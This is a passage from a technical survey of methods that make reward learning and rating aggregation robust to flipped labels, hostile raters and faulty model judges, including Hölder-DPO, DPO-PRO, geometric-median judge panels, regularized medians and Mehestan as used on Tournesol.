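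| Coverage of the data | How the error limit grows with ε | Effect of cutting ε from 4% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All directions covered well | Almost in proportion to ε | Falls by roughly three quarters |
| Good policy covered, under a stricter condition | √ε | Halves |
| Good policy covered, under a weaker condition | ε^(1/4), for small ε | Falls by 29% |

The limits also grow with the number of features and the length of the task, and they assume that the reward is linear in known features. The developer also has to supply ε, which is hard when nobody knows how many labels are bad. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents with separate rewards. The error is again almost proportional to ε with full coverage and to √ε with weaker coverage.

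### Letting extreme labels lose all weight

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, carried Hampel's redescending idea over to DPO. They calculated influence functions for DPO and four of its variants, and proved that in none of them does the influence of a flipped label fall to zero as the label becomes more extreme. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, has this property. Writing σ for σ(gap), the loss for one label is

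−(1 + γ)σ^γ + γσ^(1+γ).

A label's influence is now its influence in ordinary DPO multiplied by σ^γ. With the default γ = 2, a label that contradicts a gap of 3 has an influence of about 0.002, instead of 0.95.

Since mislabelled comparisons barely affect the fit, the fitted model can also help find them. Hölder-DPO estimates the share of bad labels and marks that share of the labels as suspect, starting with the least probable. In a test on film reviews, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large on 10,000 comparisons, flipped 10–40% of the labels and scored the results with a sentiment model. Hölder-DPO gave the highest average reward at every noise level. Its noise estimate was accurate up to 20% but then levelled off, reaching only 24% when the true share was 40%. At that noise level, about 93% of the labels it marked had been flipped. On multilingual dialogue, again with 40% of the labels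 flipped, a 12-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 64.7% with Hölder-DPO, compared with 60.2% for ordinary DPO.

It is less clear what Hölder-DPO finds in real data. Applied to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it estimated that about 25% of the labels were bad. R3M gave non-zero outlier terms to only 1.2% of the labels in its dialogue task, which used the same collection. The two methods evidently differ widely in what they treat as an error rather than a disagreement. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the comparisons that Hölder-DPO had removed, they often found a harmful request that the model should have refused and two answers that both supplied information, which reasonable raters could rank either way.

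Their theory assumes that a flipped label would be very improbable under the true preferences. This makes sense for a choice between a good answer and gibberish. But if raters split 60 to 40, a label for the less popular answer has a probability of 40%, and nothing distinguishes it from a mistake. At γ = 2, minimizing the loss is close to maximizing the number of labels the model agrees with. On one pair with 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the loss keeps falling as the fitted reward gap in A's favor grows, so the gap has no finite value, whereas the ordinary loss settles at a gap of 0.41. Part of the problem is the approximation behind the loss, which Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge is coarse. The exact version would recover the 60–40 split.

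### The cost when labels are clean

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, which narrows gaps instead of widening them. It starts from an estimate q of how often raters prefer A, and trains against the least favourable probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q. If q = 0.6, ρ = 0.1 and the model already favours A, the method trains as though only 44.5% of raters preferred A. The correction is largest when raters are evenly divided and vanishes when they are unanimous.

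It also vanishes when each comparison has a single label, as in many preference datasets, because q is then 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest getting q from several raters or from repeated queries to a model judge, or treating every label as slightly uncertain.

The test task came from a maternal-health programme in India. A language model, Llama 3 8B, wrote reward functions to direct a limited number of phone calls to the groups that a health worker wanted to prioritise. The training data were 9,500 comparisons made by a model judge. The win rate compares the resulting policy with the policy produced by the reward function in the training data. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust variant.

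| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

With clean labels, ordinary DPO beat both robust variants by at least 15 points, but with noisy labels it came last. Chance or the choice of settings probably affected the sizes of these differences, because both robust methods did much better with noisy labels than with clean ones, which robustness alone can't explain.

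On UltraFeedback, a general dataset of 60,000 comparisons, the differences were far smaller. With clean labels and a model judge, ordinary DPO won 43.8% of the time and DPO-PRO between 40.3% and 43.2%, depending on ρ. With clean labels and a reward model as the judge, DPO-PRO did better than ordinary DPO at the two smaller values of ρ. Fujisawa and colleagues found a similar drawback: ordinary DPO trained on Anthropic's data with the suspect labels removed did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. They suggest using the robust method to clean the data and a simpler one to train on what remains.

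### Bad labels and bad raters

R3M, trimmed likelihood and Hölder-DPO all measure bad data by the number of bad labels, and their guarantees or assumptions require those labels to be a small share of the total, or at least a minority. A cap on one rater's influence has to hold even when that rater supplied a large share of the labels. In the *WebGPT* data, the five busiest contractors averaged about 10% of the labels each, so a guarantee for ε = 5% wouldn't cover even one of them. In the earlier example, where one rater gave 900 labels and twenty others gave 5 each, the busy rater supplied 90% of the labels, which is beyond any breakdown point.

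These methods can even increase a prolific rater's influence. In the earlier example, A received 60 votes and B received 40, and one person cast 30 of the votes for A. The table gives the fitted gap with and without that person's votes. A positive gap means A leads.

| Method | With the person | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.7 |
| Trimmed likelihood, ε = 10% | 0.69 | −0.55 | 1.2 |
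| R3M, λ = 0.3 | 1.39 | −1.24 | 2.6 |

The robust methods reduce the weight of labels that fit badly, which are the labels on the losing side. The prolific rater's 30 votes put A ahead, so the votes for B count for less. In a real dataset the reward model also learns from other comparisons, which may correct the error. But if the same rater dominates those too, the method will tend to reduce the weight of other raters' labels when they disagree with that rater.

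The natural fix is to apply the robust estimator to raters instead of labels. A developer could first compute one score per rater for each item, then take the median or Huber estimate of those scores. The busy rater would then supply one of 21 values, or less than 5%. Hampel had already noted that a whole row of a table can be faulty, as when each row holds one rater's scores, and listed breakdown caused by such substructures among the open problems. But most of a ratings table is empty, and a developer can't directly compare scores from two raters who have judged different items or who use the scale differently.

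### Panels of model judges

When the raters are language models, the table of ratings is full, because a developer can ask every judge to score every response. Each judge then supplies exactly one point per response, so the classical guarantees apply directly to judges. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces a panel's average score with the geometric median in this setting.

Their algorithm starts from the mean of the judges' scores. It then gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by the distance from the current estimate, computes the weighted average, and repeats until the estimate stops moving. If all but a share α of the judges lie within a distance d of the true scores, the geometric median lies within

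d · (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of them. The factor is 1.11 when α is 30% and 1.74 when α is 45%, and it grows without limit as α approaches 50%. Adding judges doesn't remove this error if the share of bad ones stays the same.

Acharya and colleagues had 13 open-weight models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, score three sets of responses that already had reference scores. They formed four panels of three judges from these models. They then corrupted each judge's scores on a given response with a probability between 0 and 50%, and measured the typical error against the reference scores.

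The geometric median improved most on the mean when corrupted scores could take any value. On HelpSteer 2, where each response has five scores from 0 to 4, corrupting 40% of the scores produced an error of about 4,951 with the mean and about 9 with the geometric median. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, since a developer could block most of the attack by rejecting scores above 4.

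A harder test replaced each corrupted score with the top or bottom of the scale, chosen at random. At a corruption rate of 30%, a panel of three small models had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The 675-billion-parameter model, used alone and corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55. A median taken separately for each of the five scores did worse than the geometric median, because each score looks plausible alone and only the combination is unusual. When the corruption set scores to zero or inverted them, the mean and the geometric median were about equally good.

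With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and typically about 1% higher. That increase is small, but the benefit of using the geometric median also depends on how often judges fail badly. In these data, the judges produced unreadable output, which the software recorded as zero, in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. Those rates are far below the 30% in the main comparison, though the smallest model failed 33% of the time on the second benchmark. The mean did slightly better when the added errors were unbiased, so random imprecision is no reason to switch to the geometric median.

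A panel of three can tolerate only one bad judge. If each judge fails independently 30% of the time, at least two fail on about 22% of responses. Larger panels would help more if their members were independent, but Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' scores. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and a panel of any size reduces it no more than two independent judges would. If most of the judges share a bias, the geometric median will be biased too.

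## Lipschitz-bounded aggregation

A median protects an item's score as long as most of its raters are honest. That may be a fair assumption for a panel of model judges that score every response, but it often fails with sparse ratings, where each rater judges only a small share of the items. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) points out that when there are far more items than honest raters can get through, some items will have no honest rater. Since a lone rating is its own median, a hostile rater who looks for unrated items can give each one any score, and the trimmed mean and Huber's estimate don't prevent this.

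One rater can change the median a lot even when there are many raters. If 100 people rate an item 0 and 100 rate it 1, every value from 0 to 1 is a median, and the next rater can make it either 0 or 1.

Allouah and colleagues ask for a limit that holds whatever the other raters do. A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if

|score of a with all raters − score of a without rater i| ≤ L

for every item a, every rater i and every possible set of ratings. In other words, no rater's influence ever exceeds L. The name comes from Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Here the input changes by one rater.

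Neither the mean nor the median limits one rater's effect to any fixed L. One rating can move the mean any distance. If raters split into two camps of 100, one more rater can move the median by at least half the distance between the camps, and that distance has no limit.

### The regularized median

Suppose that each rater gives an item a single score, and that all raters use the same scale. Allouah and colleagues propose the quadratically regularized median, which is the value z that minimises

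z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is rater n's score and the sum covers only the people who rated the item. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. Each rater pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is, and the first term pulls z back towards zero with a force of z/L. So z comes to rest where

z = L × (number of ratings above z − number of ratings below z),

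or on one of the ratings, if the forces balance there.

The strong-convexity argument for linear rewards also works here, with the first term as the penalty and λ = 1/L. Each rater's term has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value, so removing one rater changes the slope of the objective by at most 1. The minimizer therefore moves by at most 1/λ = L.

For linear rewards, the limit grew with the number of labels a rater gave. Here it doesn't, because each rater has only one score per item, even if that score summarises hundreds of comparisons.

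| Ratings of the item | Median | Regularized, L = 0.1 | Regularized, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 alone | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 raters at 0, 100 at 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 raters at 0, 101 at 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

With L = 0.1, the rater who enters 100 raises the score from 0.4 to 0.5, as much as someone who enters 4 would. A rater who switches sides instead of withdrawing can move the score by up to 2L. For example, changing the 100 to −100 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.3.

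The guarantee holds for any share of honest raters. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, note that a resilient rule has no breakdown point in the usual sense. Even if every rater of an item is hostile, F of them can move its score by at most F·L.

### The pull towards zero

The table also shows that this protection keeps scores close to zero when an item has few raters. With L = 0.1, an item that four people rate at roughly 2 scores only 0.4. If n raters all report the same x > 0, the regularized median is the smaller of x and nL. An item that everybody rates 2 therefore needs 20 raters to score 2 at L = 0.1.

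No other resilient rule with the same default could get closer to x. The default is the score a rule returns when an item has no ratings. Each rater can move the result by at most L, so n raters can move it at most nL from the default, and the regularized median moves exactly that far. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues make the more general point that a resilient rule can't always return the score that all the raters agree on, or always add 10 to the result when every rater adds 10 to their rating.

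When raters disagree, the pull toward zero shifts the regularized median away from the 50th percentile. With 100 raters and L = 0.1, a regularized median of 1 has 55 ratings above it and 45 below, which puts it at roughly the 45th percentile. With 1,000 raters, the same value would be at about the 49.5th. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the regularized median always has the same sign as the ordinary median and is never further from zero.

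The pull toward zero can put two items in the wrong order. If five raters all give one item 1, its score is 0.5, while an item that twenty raters all give 0.8 scores 0.8. Training on these scores would favour the second item, mainly because more people had rated it. The pull also shrinks negative scores. If only three people have seen a dangerous response and all of them rate it −1, its score is −0.3, not far below the 0 given to a response that nobody has rated.

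### The robustified mean

On clean data, the median is less precise than the mean. Allouah and colleagues also needed a resilient rule that eventually returns the ordinary mean, because their method for putting raters on a common scale depends on it. Their Lipschitz-robustified mean works as follows for an item with n raters:

1. Compute the regularized median with L/4 in place of L, and use it as the centre.
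2. Set a radius of nL/4.
3. Move any rating outside this radius to its nearest edge.
4. Average the results.

A new rater can move the average in three ways, by at most L in total. The extra rater widens the radius by L/4, which moves the average by at most L/4. The centre also shifts by at most L/4, and the average moves no further than the centre does. Finally, the new rating enters the average with weight 1/n. It can differ from the others by at most twice the radius, so it moves the average by at most 2 × (nL/4)/n = L/2.

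For the ratings 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 with L = 1, the centre is 1 and the radius is 1.25. The 3 and the 100 both become 2.25, and the average is 1.9. Without the fifth rater, the average is 1.75. With L = 0.1, the robustified mean is 0.25 with the fifth rater and 0.2 without. Both values are half of what the regularized median gives.

If all ratings lie between −Δ and Δ, the result equals the ordinary mean once there are at least 8Δ/L raters. For Δ = 1 and L = 0.1, that means at least 80 raters. With that many, the centre lies between −Δ and Δ and the radius is at least 2Δ, so every rating is already within the radius and stays unchanged. The developer doesn't have to know Δ, which is useful when nobody has agreed on a scale.

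But the growing radius weakens the median's protection against a large minority of bad ratings. With 1,000 raters and L = 0.1, the radius is 25. If 900 honest ratings lie between −1 and 1 and the other 100 are enormous, the bad ratings raise the robustified mean by about 2.5, which puts it well outside the honest range. The regularized median would stay inside that range. The robustified mean therefore seems a better choice when the main worry is a few hostile raters than when a tenth of all raters might be hostile.

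### Quantiles and uncertain scores

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos. It replaces the regularized median with a regularized quantile, which changes how hard raters pull in each direction. For the 20% quantile, a rater whose score is below z pulls z down with a force of 1, and a rater whose score is above z pulls z up with a force of 0.25. Without the pull towards zero, these forces balance when 20% of the ratings are below z and 80% are above. This favours items that few raters dislike.

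The regularized quantile is still L-Lipschitz resilient, since no rater pulls with a force greater than 1, but the limit is now different for raising and lowering a score. With L = 0.1, a lone rater can raise an item's score by up to 0.025 or lower it by up to 0.1.

Hoang and colleagues also take into account how well the data pin down each rater's score. A person who has compared a video once has revealed much less about their opinion of it than someone who has compared it ten times. If a rater's score has uncertainty Δ (no longer the bound on the ratings), then in the median case the rater pulls on z with a force of

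distance / √(distance² + Δ²),

where the distance is between z and the rater's score. The force is close to 1 when z is many Δ away and close to 0 when z is well within the uncertainty. Suppose that a lone rater gives an item 1 and L = 0.1. The result is 0.1 if the score is certain, 0.07 if Δ = 1 and 0.02 if Δ = 5. As Δ grows without limit, the rater counts as absent.

To find Δ, Hoang and colleagues move the rater's score until the comparisons become e (about 2.7) times less likely under the fitted model. They do this separately for upward and downward moves, since comparisons may rule out a much lower score without ruling out a much higher one. A rater could feign certainty by making many consistent comparisons, but still couldn't move a score by more than L.

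### What the limit covers

The limit applies to each score separately, so a rater who judges 500 items can move all 500 scores by up to L each. A reward model trained on those scores could strongly reflect that one rater's preferences.

This also matters for privacy. Allouah and colleagues add Laplace noise with scale L/ε to each published score, and state that this gives ε-differential privacy for the whole list. That is enough noise for one score, but if a rater can move fifty scores by L each, the guarantee for the full list may be as weak as 50ε, and restoring ε-differential privacy would take up to fifty times as much noise.

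The term "Lipschitz resilience" can also refer to a weaker guarantee. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) fit one set of scores to a pool of ratings and comparisons, and prove that the scores move by at most a constant times the number of ratings and comparisons that someone adds, removes or changes. Like the privacy guarantees for single labels, this guarantee gets weaker the more comparisons a rater gives. To limit whole raters, a developer can fit each person's comparisons separately and then combine the scores with a regularized median or quantile, as Hoang and colleagues do.

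### Choosing L

A smaller L gives more protection but requires more raters per item.

| L | Most that a lone rater can move a score | Raters needed for a unanimous 1 to count in full | Raters needed for the robustified mean to equal the mean (ratings from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

L is measured in the same units as the scores, so its values can't be compared directly between projects that use different scales. An L of 0.1 is 5% of a scale from −1 to 1, but 0.1% of a scale from 0 to 100.

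Hoang and colleagues chose L = 0.1 for Tournesol by looking at the scores that different values produced. They worried that with L = 0.05 only videos with a very large number of raters would get a noteworthy score. With L = 0.2, three contributors were enough to push a video above 40 on the site's display scale, which converts a score x to 100x/√(1 + x²) and runs from −100 to 100. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos that score below 20 on this scale. With L = 0.1, two contributors can get a video to at most 19.6, so a recommendation takes at least three. That minimum assumes that supporters pull with full force, as in the regularized median. With a force of 0.25, as in a 20% quantile, it would take nine.

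In simulations with 30 users and 50 items, hostile users scored everything opposite to the consensus. When most users were trustworthy, larger values of L gave more accurate scores. Small values kept the scores positively correlated with the truth even when most users were hostile, though a system of vouching for trusted users also helped.

Developers can also use a Bayesian model to choose L. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues show that the regularized median is the most probable true score if true scores follow a normal distribution around the default and rating errors follow a Laplace distribution. If the true scores have standard deviation σ and ratings are off by b on average, then L = σ²/b. With σ = 1 and b = 1, a developer concerned only with accuracy would choose L = 1. Choosing 0.1 instead gives more protection against any one rater but pulls the score more strongly towards the default.

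### What a default score of zero assumes

In a Bradley–Terry fit, only the gaps between scores matter, so zero has no particular meaning. The regularized median, by contrast, gives unrated items a score of zero and pulls all other scores towards zero. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues allow any fixed default x₀ in place of zero by replacing z² with (z − x₀)².

Their version also scales the raters' weights to add up to 1. When new raters join, the others lose weight, so the total force away from the default never grows. Even a million raters who agree can't move the score more than L/2 from x₀. In the version by Allouah and colleagues, each rater adds force, so enough raters can overcome the pull toward the default.

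On Tournesol, people mostly rate videos they think are good. If zero were the average score of the rated videos, an unrated video would look as good as a typical recommendation. Hoang and colleagues therefore shift the scale so that about 15% of the ratings fall below zero. This amounts to assuming that 15% of the rated videos are less worth recommending than a random video on YouTube.

For a chatbot, a low default would make the system avoid kinds of response that few people have rated, including good ones, while a high default would make it hard for a few raters to flag a harmful response. The right choice probably depends on which mistake would do more damage, and that can't be determined from the ratings.

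If the developer estimates the default from the ratings, each rater's influence on that estimate needs a cap too, because anyone who can move the default can change the score of every unrated item. Hoang and colleagues use a regularized quantile for this step as well.

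## Putting raters on a common scale: Mehestan and its use on Tournesol

The regularized median assumes that a 2 from one rater means the same as a 2 from another, but often it doesn't. Allouah and colleagues give the example of peer review, where junior reviewers may avoid extreme scores while others use them freely, and some reviewers are harsh with every paper. Whether a paper is accepted then depends partly on who reviews it.

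Raters' scales also differ when a developer collects comparisons instead of scores. If the developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater, a rater who chooses consistently gets wider gaps between scores than one who wavers, and the zero point of each fit is arbitrary. If everyone had judged the same items, the developer could stretch and shift each rater's scores to the same range. But when each rater has judged only a few of the items, a rater whose scores are all low may be harsh or may have judged bad items.

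Allouah and colleagues treat a rater's scores as meaningful only up to a positive scale factor and a shift, so 1, 2, 3 and 10, 30, 50 express the same preferences. This means a rater can't gain influence by multiplying every score by fifty. The drawback is that someone who really cares fifty times as much about everything gets no extra influence either, although differences in how much one person cares about different items still count.

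### Sparse unanimity

In the easiest case, all raters hold the same opinion and differ only in their scales and in which items they have judged. A good rule should then recover the opinion they share. Allouah and colleagues call a rule sparsely unanimous if, for every list of true scores, there is a number N₀ such that the rule returns those scores, up to a factor and a shift, whenever three conditions hold:

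- Each rater's scores equal the true scores, up to that rater's own positive factor and shift.
- Any two raters are comparable, meaning that they have both judged some pair of items and neither of them scored that pair as a tie.
- At least N₀ raters have judged each item.

N₀ may depend on the true scores, but not on who judged what.

The paper's example has four items, A to D, with true scores −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the raters score A, B and C as −3, −2 and 0, which are the true scores minus 1. The other half score B, C and D as 0, 4 and 6, which are twice the true scores plus 2. Averaging these raw scores makes the gap between C and D larger than the gap between B and C, when it should be half as large.

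Allouah and colleagues prove that a method cannot be sparsely unanimous if it normalizes each rater's scores separately and then combines them one item at a time. They assume only that the method treats all raters and all items alike and behaves reasonably smoothly. The result covers both min-max normalization, which stretches each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, and standardization, followed by a mean, a median or a regularized median.

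In the proof, item 1 has a true score of 1, item 2 a true score of 2, and so on, and every rater judges items 1 and 2 and one other. After the stretch, the scores of a rater who judged item 3 become 0, 1/2 and 1, and those of a rater who judged item 100 become 0, 1/99 and 1. Every item from 3 to 100 therefore ends up with a score of 1. With 100 items, the correlation between the averaged scores and the true scores is only about 0.24, and it falls towards zero as the number of items grows.

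The missing information is in the two items that everyone judged. The gap between items 1 and 2 is 1/2 for one rater and 1/99 for the other, so the second rater's scale must be about fifty times too narrow. But to apply this information, a developer has to use some raters' scores to rescale others', which gives raters a second way to influence the results. A hostile rater can now affect items they have never judged by distorting the scales of people who did judge them. For instance, they could shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seems indifferent between two items.

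A developer could also scale every rater's scores using a few reference items. Allouah and colleagues warn that this usually rules out Lipschitz resilience, because the scores can jump when the set of reference items or raters changes.

### Mehestan's four steps

Mehestan, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues propose, is sparsely unanimous and L-Lipschitz resilient. θₙ(a) denotes the score that rater n gave item a.

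1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1:

   uₙ(a) = (θₙ(a) − n's lowest score) / (n's highest score − n's lowest score).

2. Find a scaling factor for each rater. For every comparable rater m, compute

   sₙₘ = average of |uₘ(a) − uₘ(b)| / |uₙ(a) − uₙ(b)|

   over the pairs of items (a, b) on which both gave two different scores. Then set sₙ = 1 + the robustified mean of the values sₙₘ − 1.

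3. Find a shift for each rater. For every rater m who shares at least one item with n, compute

   τₙₘ = average of sₘuₘ(a) − sₙuₙ(a)

   over the shared items. Then let τₙ be the robustified mean of these values.

4. Give item a the regularized median of the rescaled scores sₙuₙ(a) + τₙ, taken over everyone who judged it.

The robustified mean and the regularized median are the two resilient averages from Lipschitz-bounded aggregation, here with L/7 in place of L. In step 2, each comparable rater in effect votes on the factor by which to scale rater n's scores. If there are no comparable raters, the factor stays at 1. Steps 2 and 3 use the robustified mean because it has no pull towards zero once enough raters take part. A regularized median wouldn't work there, because its pull towards zero would leave raters on slightly different scales even when they agree.

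In the four-item example, after step 1, the first half of the raters have scores of 0, 1/3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the second half have scores of 0, 2/3 and 1 for B, C and D. The gap between B and C is 2/3 for both halves, so all scaling factors are 1. But the second half's scores for B and C are 1/3 lower than the first half's. With enough raters, step 3 lowers the first half's scores by 1/6 and raises the second half's by 1/6, so their scores for B and C match.

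| Method (L = 0.1 for Mehestan) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of raw scores | −3 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average after step 1 only | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Mehestan, 82 raters in each half | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Mehestan, 10 raters in each half | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

With 82 raters in each half, Mehestan recovers the true scores exactly, except that they are divided by 3 and then raised by 0.5. With ten in each half, it puts C above D, because only ten people have judged D while twenty have judged C, so the pull towards zero reduces D's score more.

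### Why each step gets a seventh of the allowance

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each combine numbers from different raters, so one rater can interfere at three points, and the effects add up.

Removing a rater changes any other rater's scaling factor by at most L/7. Since step 1 has put all scores between 0 and 1, the product sₙuₙ(a) also changes by at most L/7. Without step 1, scores in the thousands would turn a tiny change in the factor into a much larger change in the product.

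The shifts are more sensitive to one rater's departure. Each τₙₘ is the difference between two scaled scores, both of which may already have moved by L/7, so τₙₘ can move by 2L/7. The robustified mean can double a movement in its inputs, because its centre moves too, so it can move by 4L/7. The departing rater's own vote on the shift adds L/7, for a total of 5L/7.

A rescaled score can therefore move by L/7 + 5L/7 = 6L/7. This shifts the regularized median by at most the same amount, and losing the departing rater's own score for the item adds another L/7, for a total of at most L.

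So a rater's direct influence on an item is limited to L/7. The other six sevenths of the limit cover the influence the rater might have through other people's scales, including on items the rater never judged. This protection also reduces the influence of honest raters. With L = 0.1, a unanimous score of 1 needs 70 raters, instead of ten, to count in full in Mehestan's last step.

### How many raters the guarantee requires

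Allouah and colleagues prove sparse unanimity with

N₀ = (8/L) · (largest gap / smallest gap)²,

where the gaps are those between the true scores of any two items, leaving out ties. For true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L = 0.1,

N₀ = 80 · 4² = 1,280 raters per item.

The ratio of the gaps measures how much raters' scales can differ after step 1. That step stretches a gap of 1 to the full range for someone who judged only A and B, but fits a gap of 4 into the same range for someone who judged all four items. The ratio is squared because the shifts can involve two such factors multiplied together. The 8/L comes from the number of raters the robustified mean needs before it equals the ordinary mean.

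The proof uses the robustified mean with limit L, but the algorithm uses L/7. With L/7, the same argument requires seven times as many raters, or 8,960 per item.

Both figures are worst cases that must hold no matter who judged what. In the example, 82 raters for A and for D were enough, largely because the two halves already had the same scale after step 1. The problem is harder when true scores are close together. If C had a true score of −0.9 instead of 1, the smallest gap would be 0.1 and N₀ would rise to 128,000, because a rater who judged only B and C would need their scores shrunk fortyfold.

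Sparse unanimity also applies only when raters agree. A stronger requirement would be to recover any opinion shared by a majority of sufficiently active raters, but Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can meet it.

### The experiment with 150 raters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on artificial data with 150 raters and 300 items. They drew the true scores from a normal distribution and gave each honest rater a random scale and shift. Each rater judged each item with a fixed probability, called the density. To bias which scores were missing, they then deleted the scores that half of the raters gave the best 20% of items and the scores that the other half gave the worst 20%. They measured the correlation between the results and the true scores, averaged over 20 runs, for four methods: a plain median per item, a median after min-max normalization, Mehestan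 with L = 0.1, and Mehestan with no limit.

At a density of 0.1, the average item had about 12 raters, and the best and worst items had seven or eight. Twelve is about a hundredth of the 1,280 raters in the worked example, so the experiment shows how Mehestan behaves when the theorem guarantees nothing.

The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Without hostile raters, Mehestan recovered them well once the data were dense enough, while min-max normalization followed by the median did not, even at higher densities. At the lowest densities, however, the min-max method did better than Mehestan. Allouah and colleagues suggest that Mehestan then finds too few comparable raters, and a rough calculation supports this. About 60% of pairs of raters share at least two items at a density of 0.1, but fewer than one pair in 200 do at 0.02, which leaves very few pairs for finding scaling factors.

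A second test included malicious raters, who all submitted the same random scores for every item. Each honest rater judged only about 8% of the items at this density, so if a tenth of all raters were malicious, they outnumbered the honest ones on a typical item. Mehestan with no limit did poorly because the malicious raters could distort everyone's scale. With L = 0.1, it tolerated them better, and without malicious raters that limit lowered the correlation only slightly.

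This last result is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. With a limit of L/7 in step 4, twelve raters can raise an item to at most 0.17, and most honest scores at that stage are well above this. Most items would then differ only in how many people had judged them, as C and D did with ten raters in each half. The experiment may have used a looser limit within individual steps than the proof requires.

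Further tests varied the true scores and the bias. When a few items were extremely good or bad, min-max normalization squeezed all the others together, and the simpler method did very badly, while Mehestan was less affected. Mehestan also did better when each rater could judge only the top 60% or the bottom 60% of the items. In all of these tests, however, the honest raters agreed perfectly apart from their scales, unlike raters of chatbot responses.

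### From slider positions to scores on Tournesol

Mehestan's one large practical use has been on the video-rating site Tournesol, which has run an adapted version since September 2023. The adapted version is part of Solidago, the software that Hoang and colleagues describe. Solidago scores videos and doesn't train a language model. It assigns trust scores and voting rights to users, turns each user's comparisons into scores, puts those scores on a common scale, combines them and converts the result for display.

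A Tournesol user picks two videos and moves a slider to show which one they would recommend more widely, and by how much. The slider runs from −10 to 10, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which has only two possible answers, doesn't fit. Hoang and colleagues use a generalized version. Let c be the slider position divided by 10, positive if the user prefers the first video, and let g be the first video's score minus the second's. The model assumes that the probability density of c is proportional to e^(g·c). If g is 0, every position is equally likely. As g grows, positions near the preferred end become more likely, and the average position is

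10 · (coth g − 1/g),

which is 3.1 for a gap of 1, 6.7 for a gap of 3 and 9 for a gap of 10.

Fitting means minimising, for each user separately,

Σ [log(sinh(g)/g) − g·c] + 0.01 · (sum of the squared scores),

with one term in the first sum for each comparison. The penalty keeps scores finite when a user goes all the way to the end of the slider. After a single comparison at 10, the fitted gap is 10. A penalty ten times weaker would give about 32, and Hoang and colleagues rejected such a weak one because a video could get an extreme score from just one comparison. The model also guarantees that a user can't lower a video's score by making comparisons more favourable to it.

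But a slider lets users widen their own scales by giving extreme answers, which binary choices partly prevent. A single comparison at 5, halfway to the end of the slider, gives a gap of only 1.7, and moving the slider to the end makes the gap almost six times as large. Users who habitually go to the end therefore get much wider scales than cautious users, and the scaling step has to correct for this.

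### The 100 calibration raters

Hoang and colleagues dropped the min-max step from Mehestan, reasoning that comparisons on a bounded slider already give users roughly similar scales. To limit noise, they estimate the ratio between two users' scales with a regularized median instead of an average, and use only pairs of videos that both users clearly ranked. They also track the uncertainty of each factor and shift.

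The most consequential change is that only 100 users determine the common scale. The software selects those who have compared the most videos, among users with a trust score of at least 0.1. It puts these calibration raters on a common scale with each other, then fits everyone else to them. It does this partly because Mehestan's guarantee requires any two raters to be comparable, and most Tournesol users have compared too few videos for that. Comparing every user with every other would also take too long on the site's four-core server, since in the worst case the work grows with the square of the number of raters times the square of the number of items.

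Selecting calibration raters makes influence less equal. In this step, only calibration raters affect other users' scales and, through them, the scores of videos that those raters have never compared. With over 10,000 users, about 1% have this power. They are the most active users, the group whose dominance a cap is usually meant to reduce, and a user could join them by comparing a great many videos. Each calibration rater's effect on another user's scale is limited, but two users with the same voting rights can still have different amounts of influence over the final scores.

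The software also shifts the zero point of all scores by the same amount and divides them all by their typical spread. The division is needed because many scaled scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. When estimating the spread, the software weights each user's scores in inverse proportion to the number of videos they compared, so a prolific user has no more influence on the estimate than anyone else.

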